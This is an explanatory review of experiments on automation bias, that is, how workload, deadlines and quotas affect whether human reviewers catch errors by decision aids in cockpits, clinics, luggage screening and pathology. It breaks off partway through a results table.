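# Automation bias under workload, time pressure and throughput quotas

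## What automation bias is and how pressure can act on it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the machine's errors. Researchers first studied it among pilots in the early 1990s and have since found it among doctors, nurses and people who label data. It matters wherever an organisation relies on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, because someone who accepts every output won't catch any.

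A doctor may read an electrocardiogram, the trace of a patient's heartbeat, with a computer's interpretation at the top of the page. The computer is a decision aid, a system that flags, scores or recommends while a person decides. The doctor is the reviewer, who can accept, change or reject the interpretation. If the computer prints "heart attack" above a trace that shows none and the doctor orders emergency treatment, she makes a commission error, which means following wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. If the computer prints "normal" above the trace of a real heart attack and she sends the patient home, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the decision aid did not flag it. Complacency is a habit that can lead to such errors. After a year of correct printouts, the doctor may look at the traces so rarely that she would not notice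 if the software failed.

Such errors can be common. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire and gave some of them an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine. Three quarters of those pilots followed it, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026). Jovchevski and colleagues count such an error as automation bias only if other evidence contradicted the advice, as the cockpit instruments did here. They distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the reviewer never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she sees it and defers to the machine anyway. Pressure should mainly increase the weak form, because it leaves reviewers less chance to look at the evidence.

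Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias as separate topics. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought them together in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which argued that attention is central to both. They found that complacency occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated task for the operator's attention. Both experts and beginners were prone to it, and simple practice did not overcome it.

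### Three kinds of pressure

Writers on automation bias often conflate different pressures. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, for instance, lists high workload, task complexity and time constraint together as things that make automation bias more likely. Workload is how much a person must attend to at once or in a shift. A doctor with ten traces to read in a morning and a telephone that keeps ringing has a heavy workload, but no deadline on any trace. Time pressure means having less time for an item than one would choose to take. The same doctor would be under time pressure if she had fifteen seconds per trace, even without interruptions. A throughput quota is a required or expected number of items per hour or day, whether or not anyone has written it down. Under a quota of 120 traces a day, she can still spend ten minutes on a difficult one if she hurries through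 others.

Workload, time pressure and throughput quotas could each reduce verification, the comparison of a machine's output with independent evidence before accepting it, but in different ways. Competing tasks draw attention away from the machine. They may also stop people from learning how reliable it is. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators stop tracking an aid's performance for a while and rely on an earlier judgment of it. This remains a conjecture, because the participants in that experiment had only one task. Workload can also build up over hours. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) write in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

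A deadline acts more directly, by making a full check impossible. If reading the printout takes three seconds and checking the trace takes thirty, even a conscientious doctor cannot do a full check in fifteen seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count errors forced by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. This distinction matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient. A warning about over-reliance might help a doctor who had time to check and did not, but it cannot help one who had no time.

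A quota also changes what the reviewer is trying to achieve. Only finished items count towards it, so searching for errors takes time without adding to the total. An override, the decision to reject or change the machine's output, often takes longer than acceptance because the reviewer must supply a correction or a reason. There is little direct evidence that targets change people's aims in this way. In the closest experiment, reported in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, people were more willing to hand over a task when they could then turn to a bonus task. This gave them an incentive to free up time, but it was not a review quota.

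### What checking costs

*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, focuses on the difficulty of verification. Lyell and Coiera found that the bias also occurs in single-task work, such as detecting cancer on scans and reading electrocardiograms, where nothing competes for the reviewer's attention. Earlier researchers had mostly treated it as a problem of divided attention. The effort of verification may explain this finding, because checking takes time and mental effort on every item but helps only when the machine is wrong. A person can therefore skip checks even without distraction, and pressure makes the remaining checks more burdensome.

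Two years later Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured verification directly in a simulated prescribing task. Participants checked prescriptions less when the software supplied safety alerts, and when the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors. Research on explanations also links over-reliance to checking. According to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance on AI advice but reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone.

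The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment on effort, in which 2,784 participants labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. The extra effort was in correcting errors rather than finding them. A reviewer may notice a mistake and still leave it because fixing it means more work.

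Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size varies with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. They do not single out workload or deadlines. The remedies they list include stronger accountability and "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff over-rely on a system. They warn that such measures depend heavily on context, partly because people delegate to AI to save effort. They also warn that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

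### When errors are rare

When a machine is usually right, the person reviewing its output is looking for errors that rarely occur. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how rarity affects visual search. They asked observers to look for a target among other objects and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

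When targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other objects. Rarity did shift the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before answering "present", by 1.80 standard deviations toward "absent" (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished. The eye-movement research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also search less, looking at fewer objects when targets are rare.

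Caruso and colleagues expected deadlines to make this worse, but they found no significant difference in the criterion shift between tasks with short time limits, longer limits and none. They caution that experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler displays, so the comparison is rough. Slowing people down has not reliably helped either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues in which forcing slower responses brought no improvement. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

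The prevalence effect has exceptions. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let observers correct their last response. The observers caught many of their own misses, which suggests that some had answered too fast. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment with no prevalence effect, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy.

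As a machine makes fewer errors, a person reviewing its output may catch a smaller share of them even though the overall system becomes safer. At the 2005 miss rates, a reviewer checking 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 errors if the machine were wrong on half the items, and 3 of 10 if it were wrong on 1%. Her detection rate, the share of errors she catches, would fall from 93% to 70%. These miss rates come from laboratory search, which is only a stand-in for reviewing.

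### Measuring the bias, and the 26% estimate

The most direct way to measure automation bias is to have people make the same judgment before and after seeing the advice, then count the answers that change from right to wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support. In 67 of these, they reversed their first judgment to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, an automation bias rate of about 7% of all assessments.

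That is in line with older work. Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), contains a systematic review of 74 studies. Four of them reported such reversals, in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of the four, people changed a wrong answer to a right one after advice in 12% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 6%, so the advice helped on balance.

Goddard calls reversals the clearest measure of the bias, but the reversal rate understates how often bad advice misleads people, because the denominator usually includes cases in which the advice was correct. Measuring reversals may also weaken the bias, because it requires people to decide before they see a recommendation, which is a known way to reduce over-reliance.

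The alternative is to give one group wrong advice, give another group the same cases without advice, and compare their errors. The comparison accounts for people who would have been wrong without the advice. Goddard pooled four studies of this kind. Hillson (1995), Tsai (2003) and Southern (2009) tested how well participants read electrocardiograms. Sowan (2006) tested how well nurses detected errors in how drug infusions were given to children when they checked against either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

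| Study | Errors with wrong advice | Errors without the aid | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) |
| Southern | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) |
| Pooled | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) |

The often-repeated claim that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26% comes from the pooled ratio of 1.26. That is a relative increase. In absolute terms, errors rose from 42% to 54% of decisions, or about 12 percentage points. Goddard called the analysis small and indicative, and two of the four studies do not show a clear effect on their own. All four date from 2009 or earlier. The analysis compares decisions made with and without advice, rather than hurried and unhurried reviewers, so the 26% figure does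 not estimate the effect of pressure.

Citations differ on where the number came from. The healthcare magazine PSQH, in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, credits the 6% to 11% range to a 2012 paper by Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt, and the 26% to a 2014 paper by the same three. Both figures are already in the same chapter of Goddard's thesis, dated April 2012. Lyell and Coiera's review came five years later, so citations that credit them with the estimate are wrong about its origin.

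Goddard found more theory than data on how pressure affects automation bias. Several researchers had proposed that heavy workload or short deadlines make people more likely to accept the machine's answer, but Xu (2007) found that participants performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely. Goddard planned to test time pressure herself, with a limit of roughly 20 to 30 seconds per decision, but dropped the comparison when too few people took part.

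A proper test needs people with and without the aid, both with and without pressure, because hurried people make more mistakes even when no machine is involved. Suppose doctors misread 40% of difficult traces when unhurried and 55% when rushed, and wrong advice raises those figures to 50% and 65%. The rushed doctors do worse, but the advice adds ten percentage points in both conditions, and the risk ratio is lower under pressure, at 1.18 rather than 1.25. Pressure can also make the errors that result from reversals worse without making reversals more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the reversal rate stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the experts' estimates strayed further from the truth. Studies of cockpits, clinics and code review should therefore test whether pressure makes people adopt more of a machine's errors or only changes which errors they make.

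## Cockpit simulator experiments on workload

The first experimental evidence that busy people overlook an automated system's failures came from a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 participants, who flew four 30-minute sessions.

In the first experiment, participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, moved fuel between tanks to keep the levels steady, and supervised an automated system that monitored the engine gauges. The system dealt with most malfunctions without help. When it missed one, the participant had to notice the abnormal gauge reading and press a key.

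For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 56% or 88%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with the constant system detected 33% of its failures, while those with the variable system detected 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to monitor the gauges, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the system's reliability varied.

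An abnormal gauge reading was therefore easy to see for anyone looking at it. Busy participants had good reason to look elsewhere, because the target drifted constantly and a moment's neglect showed at once on the screen, whereas the gauges were usually normal when checked. If people put their attention where it makes a visible difference, they will shift it to the manual tasks. Participants whose system had just performed badly for ten minutes had a reason to keep checking it, which would explain why they stayed more alert.

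Both groups did the same three jobs, so the gap between 33% and 82% does not measure the effect of workload. The evidence on workload comes from comparing the two experiments, and from a figure that Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave in a 1997 review, *Humans and Automation*. When participants did all three jobs without any automation, they detected more than 70% of the engine malfunctions. A steady automated system thus lowered detection by nearly 40 percentage points among busy people. It can have lowered detection only slightly among people with nothing else to do, since they still caught almost everything. We would expect this pattern if workload increases automation bias and doesn't just make people worse at everything. However, the comparison is between separate groups of participants, and scores close to 100% can hide small differences.

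### From students to pilots and controllers

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Parasuraman made failures much rarer, with only one per session. Only about half of the participants caught it while they were also steering and managing fuel. People did better when monitoring was their only job, and fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session. Because each person had only one chance to catch a failure, the study gives a rougher estimate than one with dozens of failures. But it is closer to what a pilot would face, since an aircraft system that missed even one malfunction in eight would be unusually bad.

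Professional experience did not remove the effect. In a 2001 experiment by Scott Galster and Parasuraman, licensed private pilots on a simulated instrument flight detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. In a 2005 experiment by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers used software that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. When the software failed to announce one conflict, more controllers missed it than when they worked without the software. Those who missed it had also looked at the radar less, which directly supports the idea that their attention had gone elsewhere.

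Drawing on results like these, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also explain why complacency persists. When a busy person neglects a task that a machine is handling, usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit. She cannot notice that she checks too little until the machine fails while she is not looking. Parasuraman and Manzey apply the same reasoning to wrong advice. Someone may never consult the instrument that contradicts the machine, or may look at it without taking in what it shows. Eye-tracking can detect the first of these failures more easily than the second.

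### Making the other tasks harder

A later experiment by Tetsuya Sato and colleagues varied workload in finer steps than a change from one task to three. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) re-analysed its eye-movement data in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*. Forty students steered a target, answered radio messages and monitored four gauges with the help of a warning light. In the harder version of the steering task, the force pushing the target changed direction twice as often.

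The students looked at the gauges less when steering was harder. Cui and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the students' gaze, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of looks that went to part i of the screen. Entropy is zero if someone looks at only one part and highest if the looks are spread evenly across all parts. It fell from 0.72 with easy steering to 0.58 with hard steering, so the students' attention had narrowed.

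Extra radio messages had the opposite effect. Students who received 16 messages in a 20-minute trial spread their gaze more widely than those who received four. Cui and colleagues suggest that the interruptions made people scan all three tasks in anticipation of the next message. The two ways of adding work therefore affected attention differently, although both can be called "workload." The experiment is also limited as evidence about errors because the warning light sometimes gave false alarms but never failed to signal a malfunction, so students who neglected the gauges could not miss an unannounced one.

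The evidence from a simulated baggage check is more mixed. In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan had 81 students search X-ray images of luggage for knives, with a decision aid that was right 70% of the time. For half of the bags, the students also had a second task. Some counted a word or a sound in songs they listened to, and others counted a word or a symbol in a text beside the image.

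In three of the four groups, the second task made students more likely to agree when the aid reported a knife. For example, agreement rose from 65% to 72% among those listening for a sound. In the fourth group, which counted a word in the songs, it fell from 74% to 70%. Agreement with the aid's "no knife" messages changed by less than four percentage points in every group, rising in two and falling in two. These differences between groups were statistically borderline (p = 0.054 and 0.062). Phillips and Madhavan counted agreement with right and wrong advice together, so a student who agreed more often did not necessarily make more mistakes. They suggest that a demanding second task may sometimes keep people alert enough to notice the aid's errors.

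People who only watched gauges in 1993 scored almost perfectly, but the errors in reading electrocardiograms show that this does not hold for every single task. Lyell and Coiera conclude from their review that automation bias is associated with the cognitive load of the decision, whatever its source, and an abnormal gauge reading is far easier to judge than an electrocardiogram. Their evidence is limited because few of the studies they found tested the size of the bias statistically against a control group.

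### What an imperfect aid costs and saves

The experiments on complacency mostly concern failures that a machine does not announce. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both unannounced failures and wrong advice. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

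The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly half of these students followed at least five.

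The students had the correct information on the same screen and knew that it was correct, but they still followed the aid about two times in three. Excessive trust in the aid does not explain this, because they underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%.

Overall accuracy was nevertheless higher with the aid, as the average numbers of correct responses show:

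| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first and last rows are Skitka's own figures, and the middle rows are calculated from those and the error counts. Skitka's discussion section gives aided accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%. Users of the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the events the aid got wrong.

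That balance depends on how often the aid fails. Having the aid raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. The aid in this experiment mishandled 12% of events. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would disappear once the aid mishandled about 20%. The calculation also weights all events equally, which suits a laboratory score better than a cockpit, where missing a failed engine is far worse than missing a point on a map.

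This study gave every student the same steering, map and gauge tasks, so workload did not vary. The experiment therefore shows how the aid affected people who were already busy, but not whether less busy people would have made fewer errors. Students with the aid rated the work as just as difficult as those without it, and they steered no better.

In Skitka's report, students who found the tasks less difficult followed more wrong directives. This correlation conflicts with the simplest workload theory, under which someone who is coping easily should have attention to spare for checking. The causation may be reversed, since obeying the aid without checking can make the tasks feel easier. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility also made more errors of both kinds.

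### Attempts to make people check

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors by comparing 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews. The second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. However, the co-pilots were also busy, with 75 multiplication problems to work through while they monitored the screen.

Some students learned in training that they must verify every directive, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each one, but neither measure significantly reduced errors. Students who had learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. One possible reason is that a directive gives forewarned students something to doubt, but they have no cue to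 check for an event that the aid fails to announce.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told different groups of students that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their steering. Another group did not have to justify anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response time or steering did not reduce errors.

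This result is the closest these experiments come to a throughput quota, because quotas and response-time targets both make people accountable for speed. Here, that accountability did not protect against the machine's errors, though the experiment did not find that it made errors more common. But the students did not have to finish a set number of items, and they were doing a laboratory task for about an hour, with no job to lose.

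In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew simulated flights in a modern automated cockpit, with several opportunities to miss a failure or follow a false warning. Some of the pilots knew they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect on their errors. Regardless of group, pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

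The two results may not conflict. Airline pilots already answer to an employer, a regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's request adds little accountability, whereas students in a laboratory start with almost none. With 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The finding about felt accountability is weaker evidence than it appears, because Mosier and colleagues looked for it after the fact. Careful pilots may tend to describe themselves as accountable, and if so, making careless pilots feel accountable might not make them check.

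The same pilots also tended to remember instrument readings that had never appeared. They had expected those readings to accompany the event, and they cited them when explaining their decisions. A pilot who says he verified a warning may therefore be sincere but mistaken, which is a problem for any organisation that relies on its reviewers' own accounts of how carefully they check.

### Whether looking away is a mistake

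Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, objected to calling these operators complacent. He set out the argument with Toshiyuki Inagaki in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) and again on his own in 2003. An operator can't watch everything at once, so she has to sample, looking at each instrument from time to time. How often she should look depends on how often that instrument shows a problem, how serious a missed problem would be and what else needs her attention. A system that rarely fails needs few looks. Even an operator who samples at the best rate will miss some failures because they occur between looks.

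In Skitka's simulation, a gauge that entered its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Even a conscientious participant who checked it every thirty seconds would catch only about a third of unannounced failures. If steering needed the rest of the participant's time, thirty seconds might be the right interval. Moray therefore argued that missed failures cannot prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out the best sampling rate and show that people looked less often.

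Parasuraman and Manzey took the objection seriously, and part of their reply rests on an experiment that tried to meet Moray's standard. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis. The students typically skipped some of them before accepting the aid's proposal. This shows incomplete verification without relying on missed failures. It does not quite settle the dispute, because Moray's standard was the best rate of checking, and a full check may take more effort than it is worth.

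In the 1993 experiment, participants whose system varied in reliability caught 82% of its failures while doing the same three tasks as participants whose system's reliability was constant. It was therefore possible to do all three tasks and still catch most failures. Whether the extra monitoring was worth the effort depends on how much it detracted from the other tasks.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which undercuts the idea that people should monitor a more reliable system less. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had used a strategy with a higher penalty than necessary. But their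 monitoring became more efficient over time. Complacency should have made it worse, so something else may have caused their poor performance.

Skitka's results are hard to square with a sensible trade of gauges for steering. If students with the aid had looked away from the gauges in order to steer better, their steering should have improved, and it did not measurably do so. On the other hand, the more often they thought the aid gave wrong directives, the fewer errors they made, according to the table of correlations. That is what Moray would expect of people who adjust their checking to the machine. (Skitka's text draws the opposite conclusion from the same table, that those who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.)

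Operators miss the failures under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If they check less than they should, training or accountability might get them to check more. If they already divide their attention as well as anyone could, watching the machine more closely will only cause mistakes in their other work. An employer who wants more failures caught will then have to give them less to do.

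## Experiments with a time limit on each decision

People in the cockpit simulations had several jobs at once, so it is hard to tell whether they missed failures because they were looking elsewhere or because they had too little time. Other researchers have given people a single task and limited the time for each decision. If a short limit makes these people follow the machine more often, competing work cannot be the reason.

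In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants depended on the aid more under time pressure, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

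Both results can follow from the same behaviour. Suppose a person is right about 75% of images when she judges them herself, and accepts the aid's answer without checking on a share d of them. If those images are a random selection, her accuracy is

accuracy = d × A + (1 − d) × P

where A is the aid's accuracy and P is her own. Suppose also that she accepts 40% of the aid's answers unchecked when she has plenty of time and 80% when she is rushed.

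| Aid's accuracy | Her accuracy with plenty of time | Her accuracy when rushed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 91% |
| 55% | 67% | 59% |

Relying more on the aid raises her accuracy if the aid is more accurate than she is and lowers it if the aid is less accurate. Rushing would probably also harm her own judgment, but the table doesn't include this effect. If her own accuracy fell to 65% under pressure, the figures in the last column would be 89% and 57%.

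With either aid, she accepts twice as many of its errors when rushed. The better aid makes five errors in 100 images, and she accepts two of them unchecked when she has time and four when she doesn't. With the worse aid, the number she accepts rises from 18 to 36. Time pressure can therefore increase automation bias while improving accuracy, and an experimenter who measures only overall accuracy will miss the increase in bias.

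Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure might stop people from under-using reliable machines. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) reports that in earlier research, operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while rushed operators equalled or beat it. (The formula assumes random acceptance and can never give a result above both A and P, so operators who beat the aid must have had some sense of which advice to reject.) The 2013 experiment also varied the difficulty of the search, and time pressure helped mainly when targets were hard to find. The formula predicts this, since a person who can easily see the target gains little from the aid's advice.

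### Luggage X-rays

Experiments on airport screening give less reason to think that deadlines help. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of a bag. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, participants with an aid received its advice before inspecting the image. In the second, they received it afterwards and then made a final decision.

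The shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid in the experiment where advice came before the inspection, but only for people working alone in the experiment where it came afterwards. Neither experiment showed any benefit from time pressure, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the effect of a deadline, but only if people look at the image before they get its advice. They compared the two orders across separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

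Later papers describe reliance in these experiments differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites them as a case of people relying less on the aid under time pressure. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasise that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people may accept much bad advice without accepting more of it when rushed. Either way, the screeners did not show the increase in reliance that Rice and colleagues found.

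A follow-up, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), measured how thoroughly people searched. The 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife. They saw the whole image for a fifth of a second before a grey cover hid it. They then used the mouse to move a small window across the image, revealing about 6% of it at a time, which let the researchers record how much each person had uncovered. For half of the images, participants first saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 85% of the time.

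Participants with five seconds detected threats less accurately, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag was safe. A common theory of visual search predicts this difference between safe and dangerous bags. People stop searching when they find a weapon, but they must look through the whole bag to be sure it is safe, so a deadline mostly shortens searches of safe bags. A bag containing a weapon the aid has missed looks just like a safe one until the person reaches the weapon, so a shorter search should lead to more omission errors. This experiment could hardly test that, because the aid missed only two weapons per participant, one in each block of 60 images. Its other mistakes were false alarms.

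The aid did not protect these participants from the effects of the deadline. It made performance slightly worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to its moderate reliability. Some of the harm from the deadline may reflect unfinished searches rather than bad decisions, since participants knew that failing to answer in time would count as "no threat".

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

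Most participants in these experiments were novices with no professional stake in the answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* instead tested experts. They were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half of them had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, not a simulated one, and it was highly accurate on about half of the images but made substantial errors on the rest.

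The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Of the 38 reversals from right to wrong, 19 happened in the 280 assessments made under the countdown and 19 happened without it.

Equal counts of reversals are weak evidence that time pressure has no effect on how often they occur. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly ±4 percentage points, even if we treat every assessment as independent. The data are therefore compatible with an increase from 7% to 11%.

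The size of the errors did differ. In the reversed cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though they had too few cases for a formal test and rely on the averages alone. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7 points. The standard error of the difference is therefore about six points, so the 8.4-point gap could easily have arisen by chance.

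The researchers' explanation for the larger errors is that rushed experts moved further toward the AI's estimate. A standard measure of such movement is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its answer.

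If the true value was 20%, this expert has crossed the 25% threshold and made a reversal, with an error of 10 points. At a weight of 0.8, she would have settled on 36%, which is still one reversal but with an error of 16 points. Reversals can thus become larger without becoming more common. They would probably still become somewhat more common, because a heavier weight would push some people over the threshold who would otherwise have stopped short of it. At a weight of 0.2, for instance, this expert would have settled on 24% and made no reversal.

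The formula has no answer when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it produces values below 0 or above 1 when people move away from the advice or overshoot it. The pathology researchers therefore used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The two versions agree whenever the final estimate lies between the initial estimate and the advice, but differ if the expert moves away from the advice. If she had gone from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's 40%, the weight of advice would be −0.5, but the adjusted measure would be 0.25. Her disagreement would then count as mild reliance, as would any random difference between two estimates made two weeks apart.

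Average reliance on this measure rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The increase is probably real but too small to explain the larger errors. Even if the AI's estimate were 100 points away from the expert's, an extra 0.06 in reliance would move her estimate only six points. Either reliance rose much more in the reversed cases than elsewhere, or part of the 8.4-point gap is due to chance.

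A separate analysis, which took the direction of movement into account, estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the expert's own first estimate and on the AI's. The weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers did not formally test these differences, but they are in the same direction as the change in the reliance measure.

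Moving halfway toward advice is usually sensible if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person being advised. The pathology experts also had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than they had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less.

The experts' average error was lower with the AI, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Rushed experts who had the AI were therefore more accurate, on average, than unhurried experts who did not. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because the round with AI always came second and used the same images. The AI also appeared to reduce the error added by the countdown, but the interaction was far from significant (p = 0.46).

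### Advice before or after a first answer

In the luggage experiments, it seemed to matter whether people saw the advice before or after making up their own minds. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) studied this order directly with logic puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, one that worked less well 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that a participant adopted.

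Participants under time pressure saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. It turned red at zero, but they could keep working. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, and the timer appeared in every other block. Among those who always saw the AI's recommendation first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

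One likely reason is that people who had already worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so the blocks without a timer were still somewhat hurried. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer throughout or without it.

| When the AI gave its recommendation | Over-reliance, no timer → timer | Accuracy, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer |
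|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person answered | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
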